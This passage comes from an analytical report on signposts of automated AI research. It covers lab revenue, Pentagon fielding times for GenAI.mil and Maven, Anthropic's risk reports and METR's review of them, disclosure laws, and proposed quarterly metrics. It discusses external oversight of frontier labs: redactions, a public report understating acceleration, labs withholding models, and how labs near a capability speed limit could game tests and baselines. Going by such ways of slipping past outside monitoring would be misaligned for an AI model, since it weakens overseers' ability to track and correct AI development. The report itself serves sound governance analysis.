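Losses pull the other way, because investors are covering part of the cost of what customers buy. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. Much of that went on research, but if OpenAI had to raise prices to cover its costs, some of the demand would disappear. Anthropic's revenue is a better guide to what customers will pay, since its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only 4% of sales. (Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.)

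A chip shortage could produce a false alarm on the first test. The Business Times quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money to build data centres, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if lenders cut their funding. Anthropic's revenue would then stall while its models kept improving, as it would if the company had decided to keep the models for research.

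## Do government fielding times tell the trajectories apart?

A firm that falls behind on AI can lose customers to a rival. Government departments face less of that pressure in peacetime and have stricter rules about security and spending, so one would expect them to adopt AI slowly. *Fielding time* is the time from when a model becomes available to when a government or military organisation uses it routinely. The cases with the clearest dates come from the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its recent fielding times range from eight weeks to almost nine years, partly because people choose different start and end points.

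### The steps between a model and its use

ChatGPT's route into the Pentagon is a useful example because most of the dates are public. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI then announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools. According to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, but it launched only on 31 August.

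Security and integration probably took much of those seven months. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information, so each model needs an Impact Level 5 security authorisation. A former defence official told Nextgov/FCW that engineers also have to find computing power, track what each user may see, and assemble the data the model will use. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Testing and integration therefore overlap, so adding up the length of each step would overstate the total time.

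The next step is training, and department employees can take free live and on-demand courses (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A task force also works with military units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to streamline their work with AI (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Nobody has announced a date on which ChatGPT became part of any unit's routine, so the seven months measure only the time to access.

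AI may shorten some of these steps. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is testing AI agents on the paperwork for security authorisations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, but it might reduce paperwork, which is one of them.

### Access, pilots and changed operations

Most published numbers measure access. GenAI.mil had a million users within a month of its launch in December 2025 and 1.7 million by July 2026, out of about 3 million who could use it. These are "unique users", which normally includes anyone who has logged in even once. The department was still citing 1.7 million at the end of August, so growth may have slowed. BGR reports that early users liked the portal for writing memos and making slides, but some doubted it could do much more.

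A success in one unit is better evidence, but it may not spread to others. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks. A much larger staff would traditionally have needed six to nine months, so this was roughly four to six times as fast. But the department chose this example for testimony to Congress, and it covers a single document.

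Changing an operation usually means giving up the old way of doing it, as factory owners did when they finally removed their steam-age shafts and belts. The Pentagon's clearest case is Maven, a system that analyses battlefield data and identifies possible targets. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war.

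### How long fielding has taken

| Case | Start | End | Time | Age of the model when fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 major US weapons programmes | Programme start | First usable capability | 132 months on average | Does not apply |
| Maven in the US military | April 2017 | In every combatant command by March 2026 | Up to 8 years 11 months | Varied, as models changed |
| GenAI.mil portal | August 2023, first generative AI task force | 9 December 2025 | 28 months | Gemini version not reported |
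| Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil | February 2026, public release | April 2026 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 9 February 2026, announcement | 31 August 2026 | 203 days | Version not reported |
| ChatGPT in US federal agencies | November 2022, public launch | In use by January 2025 | At most 26 months | Version not reported |
| Maven at NATO | 25 March 2025, purchase | Use planned within 30 days | 30 days, if on schedule | Not reported |

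The weapons figure comes from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO also found that 17 programmes still in progress are expected to take 149 months on average. GAO measures from before the weapon exists, whereas the Pentagon bought Gemini as a finished product. Much of the eleven years is therefore spent on what Narayanan and Kapoor call invention and innovation, and comparing it with the eight weeks would greatly exaggerate how much faster the Pentagon adopts software than weapons.

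GAO's cases support this explanation. Of 40 programmes that used a faster route meant to take at most five years, 18 began with immature technology, and many struggled to finish developing it in time. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

Maven took four years, six or more than nine to field, depending on which milestone counts as the end. The military used it during the Kabul airlift of 2021, four years after the project began. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the data company Palantir replaced Google, an early partner that left in 2018 after its employees protested. In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), Palantir said Maven became a programme of record, with its own place in the budget, in 2023. Yet in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the Maven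 Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September.

NATO could plan to start using the system within 30 days because it already worked when NATO bought it. The 30-day figure comes from *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, and excludes the time NATO spent negotiating.

Judging by the GenAI.mil rows, building the first secure platform seems to take years, while upgrading a model on it takes weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived in just over a quarter of the time ChatGPT took, because Google's software was already on the portal. The 28-month figure overstates how long some troops waited for a chatbot, since they had earlier military tools such as NIPRGPT.

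Civilian agencies were using ChatGPT at least 19 months before the Pentagon added it to its portal. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reports that by June 2026 federal workers could also use GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's latest model. So one government can have several fielding times for the same product.

### Separating slow institutions from fast progress

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. In the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and he made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for choosing models to buy.

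Gemini 3.1 Pro missed this target by 26 days, although Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) says users had been trying a preview version for several weeks. As before, the capability gap equals the rate of progress times the delay. The table shows this gap at the industry's recent rate of 15 ECI points a year and at twice that rate, assuming that the Pentagon receives the best public model each time.

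| Delay after public release | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the target) | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 56 days (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 203 days (as long as ChatGPT took) | 8.3 points | 16.7 points |

If the Pentagon nearly halved its delay and met its target just as the pace of AI progress doubled, the gap would still grow from 2.3 points to 2.5. Someone who tracked only the gap might conclude that the reforms had failed.

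The target also doesn't count the time a laboratory holds a model back before releasing it. By early November, Anthropic had held back one model for more than three months. If Google had done the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Pentagon would have received a model about five months old, and the government's own procedures would account for less than 40% of the delay. Meeting the target would have reduced the total to four months. In an intelligence explosion, laboratories might hold back their best models for much longer, so the Pentagon could fall further behind those models even if it met its target every time.

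### Orders and disputes

Both trajectories predict slow fielding. Fast fielding is less expected, but a minister's order can cause it. Lopez reports that when GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth told all staff to start using it in their daily work immediately. Military Times reports that a January memo directed Navy organisations to move to the portal by 30 April. In late April the Pentagon's chief data officer nevertheless called the growth "organic" and said the department was not prescriptive about how people used the tools. The portal gained a million users in a month, but with an order like Hegseth's, that could happen in either trajectory.

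Maven's user numbers also jumped after an order. Tom's Hardware put them at more than 20,000 in March 2026, the month Feinberg ordered stable funding for the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put them at more than 100,000 by 22 September. The war with Iran gave the military another reason to use it. Some of the increase may also come from different ways of counting, since Palantir claimed "tens of thousands" of users in 2024, when the Tom's Hardware figures imply about 5,000.

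Simpler procurement can have the same effect. Hegseth's memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. If fielding times fall because officials skip some testing, the drop is weak evidence about whether AI is improving itself.

A contract dispute can delay a model that is otherwise ready to use. In December 2025, officials said Claude would soon join GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted terms barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon insisted on access for all "lawful purposes". Hegseth's January memo had made the conflict harder to avoid by requiring "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

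In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a final deadline at the end of September, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and told personnel to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". A few days later, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal, but Claude was still not on it.

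By then, Claude had waited more than eight months, mainly because of a disagreement about its use. Including that wait in an average would make the Pentagon look technically slower than it was. The dispute could even reverse earlier fielding, because Maven itself used Claude, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Announcements are unreliable because officials and journalists sometimes treat an agreement as a launch. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described Grok as the second model to join the portal, but the Pentagon didn't launch Grok there until more than six months later.

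A fairer measure would follow models from one supplier already on the portal and record how long units took to stop using an old procedure after each release. If that time fell from years to months without a new order or weaker testing, it would be good evidence of fast adoption. It would also count against the expectation that institutions need decades to reorganise, but it would not show whether an intelligence explosion was happening inside the laboratories.

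### When officials want to see unreleased models

Hegseth's 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public. An official who expected AI research to accelerate inside the labs would have good reason to ask for earlier access, or to ask to place staff where they could watch the research. Such a request would be better evidence of what officials believe than a fielding time is.

It would still be weak evidence that they are right. Officials also want early access to check models for cyber and biological dangers. In late 2024, when AI did very little AI research, British and American government institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

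Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials would seek access with a probability of 0.6 if they expected an explosion and 0.3 if they did not. A request would then double the odds that they expected one. But suppose the probability that they expect an explosion is 0.5 if one is coming and 0.25 if it is not. The probabilities of a request are:

- explosion-driven: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45
- diffusion-driven: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.375

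The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, which raises a 50% probability to about 55%. The request adds no evidence if officials based their opinion on public reports the observer has already taken into account.

Officials' actions after they gain access to an AI laboratory could be more informative. Government staff inside the laboratory might see unreleased models' test scores and records of how much of the research AI was doing. If those staff had been sceptical beforehand and their government then began emergency planning, they would probably have seen something the public had not. An observer would need to know what kind of access they had, because a model that was unusually good at hacking could prompt the same response without speeding up research.

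The Pentagon's published plans mostly move expertise in the other direction. In a contract notice, the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, describes its awards to AI companies as a way to bring leading AI talent to the department's problems. This makes sense if the main difficulty is using AI rather than knowing what the laboratories will invent next. Hegseth's memo likewise treats adoption rates as "decisive variables".

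He also wants to bypass procedure, and so did the participants in RAND's exercises who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Impatience with procedure therefore doesn't show whether an official expects an explosion or simply wants to adopt AI before a rival does. Outsiders also can't conclude much from the lack of a public plan to put officials in laboratories, because Hegseth's memo has a classified annex.

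## Which signposts can be followed from outside the laboratories?

For most of the candidate signposts, the easier one is to track, the less it tends to reveal about the feedback loop. The date ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal is public, for example, but nobody outside OpenAI can look up how much faster its researchers work than they did a year ago.

The table ranks the candidate signposts by how well each would distinguish strong laboratory feedback from weak. The ratings are judgements, and the delay is the time between an event and the release of the first public data on it.

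| Signpost | Diagnostic value | Public source | Frequency | Delay | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of internal models, allowing for compute | High | System cards, risk reports, METR's assessment | Irregular | 1 to 4 months | Moderate, through the choice of tests and baseline |
| AI's part in major research decisions | High | None | – | – | High, because staff may not answer honestly |
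| Progress of the public frontier, allowing for compute | Fairly high | Epoch AI's index | With each major release | Weeks, plus the time laboratories hold models back | Moderate, because developers can train for the tests |
| Compute for research compared with compute for customers | Moderate | Prospectuses and company accounts | Quarterly at best | 6 to 13 weeks | Low for the total, higher for the split |
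| AI-led share of research | Low now, higher above about 80% | Anthropic's index | Irregular | Weeks | High, because the laboratory rates itself |
| Internal-released gap, in months | Low to moderate | Risk reports, leaks, METR's assessment | Irregular | Months | High, because the laboratory picks the release date |
| Revenue compared with capability | Low | Company accounts | Quarterly | 6 to 13 weeks | Low |
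| Business adoption | Very low for feedback, high for adoption | Census Bureau survey | Every two weeks | Weeks | Low |
| Government fielding times | Very low | Announcements and audits | Irregular | Days to a year | High, because an order can change them |

Outsiders can follow the public frontier, business adoption and the accounts of listed companies without a laboratory's permission. They can also use public tests to check a laboratory's own figures. After Anthropic published its index score for Claude Mythos Preview, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the score to forecast the model's METR time horizons. He expected about 40 hours at 50% success, which was beyond the range of METR's tests, whose longest task took 30 hours. At 80% success he expected about 6 hours, and he said in advance that this was the figure to watch.

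Outsiders can see the AI-led share and the speed-ups in system cards only because a company chose to publish them, and small choices in the analysis can change these figures a great deal. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two results that Anthropic calculated from the same series of scores. If the faster trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold speed-up. Starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives a 4.28-fold speed-up, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but that result depends almost entirely on Mythos. An outsider who picks the starting point after seeing the scores can get either result.

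Other facts require access to the company, including what caused a speed-up, how researchers spend their days, and when staff get a new model. Brinsa considers that last date one of the most useful in METR's assessment. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as publicly released models.

### The August report in two versions

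Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a good test of voluntary disclosure because an outside organisation has read both the public and private versions. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version contained some useful information for outsiders. For example, it discussed Model 2, which customers still could not buy in November, so anyone could have started timing the delay before its release in August.

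The public report was much less informative about the pace of research. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from an indicator in the private version. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

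The public wording would also have been true if the speed-up were 1.2. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, if AI causes the whole speed-up, 1.2 implies a loop strength of 0.17 and 1.97 implies 0.49. A reader of the public report therefore could not tell whether the loop was weak or about halfway to sustaining itself. One sentence giving a central estimate and a range would have made the difference clear.

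The correction also came late. The report assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published its review 113 days later, on 5 November. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now improves 1.9 times as fast, its best model gained almost 9 points in that time, which is more than the gap of about 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

METR's May review of the previous report, from February, had a similar outcome. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests had found that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

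That second reason applies only to a released model, which thousands of people can try. If Model 2 had automated a field of research, only Anthropic and a few invited outsiders could have noticed.

| | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review | May 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What METR saw | The report and some non-public material | The private version, internal test scores, training data and interviews |
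| Is the catastrophic risk low? | METR agreed that it was very low | METR agreed that it was low |
| Main criticism | The evidence did not support the conclusion | The models may already have crossed the early warning threshold |

An outsider could therefore reasonably trust Anthropic's overall verdict more than the measurements behind it, although two reports are a short record. In May, METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, and the private August report contained some, including the one that produced the figure of 1.97.

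Self-reports can also contain honest mistakes. According to the blog post about the August report, Anthropic had only recently discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, and then had to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. Disclosure rules cannot make a company report a problem it has not noticed, but an outside reviewer might find it.

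Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested such a review. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that the Trust had not done so. METR saw the private version at Anthropic's invitation.

### What disclosure laws supply

A legal duty to report would make outsiders less dependent on invitations. But most existing rules were written out of concern about catastrophic harm, so under them companies report how dangerous their models are, not how fast the research is going.

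| Rule | Must companies report on internal use? | Must they report research automation? | Who receives the reports | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Not as a separate figure | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Not as a separate figure | A new state office | January 2027 |
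| EU code for general-purpose AI | Partly, within the risk assessment of a model for sale | As one capability to consider | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| US securities law | Only if it matters to investors | Only if it matters to investors | The public | When a company offers shares to the public |

California's SB 53 comes closest to what an observer needs. Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A laboratory that thought automated research was making its models harder to control should mention it there. But the law does not require developers to report how much AI speeds up their research or what share of it AI leads. It also exempts the summaries from public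 records requests, so state officials could learn of an acceleration without the public being able to find out.

Developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, and a report with each new frontier model. These documents describe procedures and finished models, so they help in judging safety but reveal little about how fast a laboratory is progressing. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of serious safety incidents, but it may not show an acceleration, because a laboratory can double its speed without having such an incident.

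The RAISE Act is based heavily on SB 53. It will probably give a second state government similar information, but the public little that is new.

The European code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider. Because the report is tied to market release, a model that a laboratory keeps entirely to itself may never require one. This is a serious weakness in using the reports as a signpost, because an intelligence explosion would give laboratories more reason to keep models to themselves.

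Securities filings are public, regular and risky to falsify. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, as Globes' *זו כבר קריסה* reported. As a newly listed company, Anthropic has to publish quarterly accounts within 45 days of the quarter's end and annual accounts within 90 days of the year's end. Outsiders will be able to track its revenue and research spending, but it doesn't have to disclose how much of the research AI does.

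The warnings in such filings deserve less weight than the financial accounts. A company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue if it happens, so its lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold would have been a sensible precaution even if the company thought this unlikely.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

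METR has worked at Anthropic under more than one set of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had far more access, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. Without that right, readers could not have known that the published evidence was the weaker part of the case.

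Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading laboratories. KSL reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan. Embedded evaluators could record the same figures every quarter, whereas METR had 11 weeks to reconstruct more than two years of them. They could also try the unreleased models, which METR neither requested nor received permission to do.

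An evaluator who sees everything but can publish nothing may improve the laboratory's own decisions without informing the public. To avoid this, the evaluator and the laboratory could agree, before either knows the results, on a short list of figures to publish. If the laboratory later withheld a figure, outsiders would know which one was missing.

The White House accord is less specific. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety procedures without measuring how fast its research is accelerating.

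GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published a day earlier, asks for the measurements themselves. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance, and the paper's many authors include Alan Chan, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton. They want governments to obtain visibility into automated research, for instance through embedded auditors and compulsory reporting of four things:

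- how much of AI research and development is automated;
- how fast AI is progressing;
- how companies divide their research spending;
- whether and how AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

This list covers most of what the laws leave out. Pace and the role of AI in decisions are the most useful items for telling an intelligence explosion from gradual diffusion, while the automated share and the division of spending would help explain a change in pace. Clark and Pachocki's support matters because their companies hold the data, but they signed as individuals, and neither company has promised to publish all four items.

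GovAI also suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. This would make the measurements harder for outsiders to trust, because a laboratory near the limit would have a reason to choose a test that shows slower growth or a faster baseline for comparison. Someone other than the laboratory would have to choose the tests and set the baseline before the limit took effect.

Congress could also demand the existing evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which could reveal what METR saw in October. But this would be a one-time disclosure, and observers need repeated ones.

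### Clues from power, hiring and publication

Observers without inside information can look for side effects of automated research, but each also has an ordinary explanation that would be at least as likely if AI were spreading gradually.

| Outside proxy | Change that might suggest an explosion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power and debt | Construction speeds up sharply | Companies expect more customers, or investors are too optimistic |
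| Hiring | Research vacancies fall while models keep improving | The company is cutting costs or has filled its posts |
| Release intervals | New models arrive more often | The company is dividing the same progress into smaller updates |
| Published research | A laboratory stops describing its methods | It does not want to help competitors |

Data centres are hard to hide because they need permits, grid connections and loans. The US Federal Reserve now tracks this borrowing in its half-yearly stability report. Schroeder (2026) reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* that companies had issued $680 billion of debt related to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up nearly a third of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

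The Fed compares the AI investment boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Telecom companies laid enormous amounts of cable because they expected customers to need it. Heavy investment shows what lenders and companies expect, and they could be wrong.

Power and debt are more useful for ruling out explanations. If the index rises twice as fast while data-centre capacity grows at its old rate, added compute is a less likely cause. Capacity is only a rough guide to research compute, however, because most data centres house both research and customer services, and a laboratory can move chips from one to the other without outsiders noticing.

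Hiring has a similar use. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that recruitment was probably the biggest reason for Anthropic's speed-up. If a laboratory's research staff doubles in a year, the added staff probably account for some of its extra progress. A fall in vacancies is harder to interpret, because a company may stop advertising for many reasons and still recruit privately.

Intervals between releases are the easiest of these clues to misread. A laboratory that gains 15 points a year can release three models in that time, each 5 points better than the last, or six, each 2.5 points better. The second schedule looks twice as fast, but progress is the same. Observers should count points gained per year rather than launches.

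Laboratories also became secretive before AI could do much of their research. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. If laboratories don't disclose their methods today, they may just be continuing that policy. The number of papers could even rise, since OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models.

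Share prices change by the second, but they reflect both a company's prospects and sentiment across the market. Globes reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell more than 12% on the second, when the Nasdaq index lost over 5%. The price could have reversed like this without any change in the feedback loop.

Several of these signposts can also appear together for a single ordinary reason, such as a successful funding round. A laboratory that raises a lot of money will build more, hire more and release more models.

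### How much can a laboratory safely publish?

Anthropic argues that explaining its speed-up would help its rivals, which is plausible if the explanation revealed its methods. If the public knew which part of AI training had sped up most, every other laboratory would know where to use its own research agents first.

This argument is less convincing for totals, because a rival can't learn what to change from a figure like "twice as fast". Infobae reports that Anthropic published a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, so the company evidently did not consider such a figure too dangerous to release. It has also published the AI-led share.

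The line between reporting a total and revealing a method isn't always clear. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and a separate figure for each stage of training would reveal quite a lot about a laboratory's strategy. Even a single total is of some use to a competitor. A laboratory that learns its rival has doubled its pace knows that doubling is possible, and may cut back on safety work to catch up.

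Laboratories could reduce that risk by publishing a range, such as 1.5 to 2.5, while giving regulators the details. They could instead publish exact figures a few months late, but the faster progress is, the more outdated those figures will be. A laboratory gaining 30 points a year will have moved 7.5 points beyond a figure that is three months old.

The date on which most employees gained access to each model would be particularly easy for laboratories to disclose. It reveals nothing about how they trained the model, and anyone could use it to calculate how many months passed between employee access and release. If laboratories worried about announcing products early, they could publish the date a quarter later.

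### Five figures to update every quarter

An outsider could learn a good deal from five figures. The thresholds below are proposals, and no laboratory or government has adopted them.

| Figure | Source | Latest value | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the frontier ECI over the past 12 months | Epoch AI | About 15 points a year | 22 points, then at least 25 a quarter later, without faster growth in training compute |
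| A laboratory's speed-up over its pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | System cards, risk reports and evaluators | 1.9 at Anthropic | 2.5, and still rising in the next report |
| AI-led share of research | Anthropic's index | 26% in August 2026 | 80%, while the published speed-up is also rising |
| Share of compute spending that goes to training, research and internal use | Anthropic's filings | At least 66% in the first half of 2026 | 76% within a year, while customers still want more than the company can supply |
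| Share of American firms using AI | Census Bureau | 22% in July 2026 | A rise of 12 percentage points in a year |

**The frontier ECI** needs two readings because of what happened with Mythos. If the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the gain over the past 12 months will be 22.5 points after six months and about 26 after nine. If the pace stays at 15 but there is a single jump of 8 points, the gain will be 23 points on both dates. The six-month reading would therefore be alarming in either case, and the nine-month reading would show whether the faster pace had lasted. If laboratories hold models back for three months, both readings will be three months late.

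**The published speed-up** has a threshold well above 2 because even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can double the rate of progress. A figure that passes 2.5 and keeps rising would be harder to explain with such a weak loop. The fixed baseline stops a laboratory from choosing a new starting point each time it publishes a figure.

**The AI-led share** can be checked against a forecast by Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If the share is still below half in July 2027, progress will have been slower than he estimated.

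**The compute share** is the weakest of the four figures about laboratories, since it also rises when a company trains a larger model. It is listed because it should come from accounts that the company cannot easily withhold or manipulate. If the quarterly accounts do not separate compute from other costs, observers will have to estimate the share, as journalists did with the prospectus.

**The Census figure** measures adoption. Its threshold is about double the recent rate of increase. If the figure passes that threshold while the ECI and the published speed-up do not pass theirs, AI is spreading quickly without strong laboratory feedback.

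To limit false alarms, only the ECI and the published speed-up should each be enough on their own to justify an alarm about an explosion. If each figure independently has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 19% with two figures and 41% with all five.

Some values will be missing, because no law requires a laboratory to publish its speed-up or AI-led share. The observer should record them as missing rather than repeat Anthropic's mistake of counting an unanswered survey question as a "no". Updates at the end of March, May, August and November would come just after the deadlines for company accounts.
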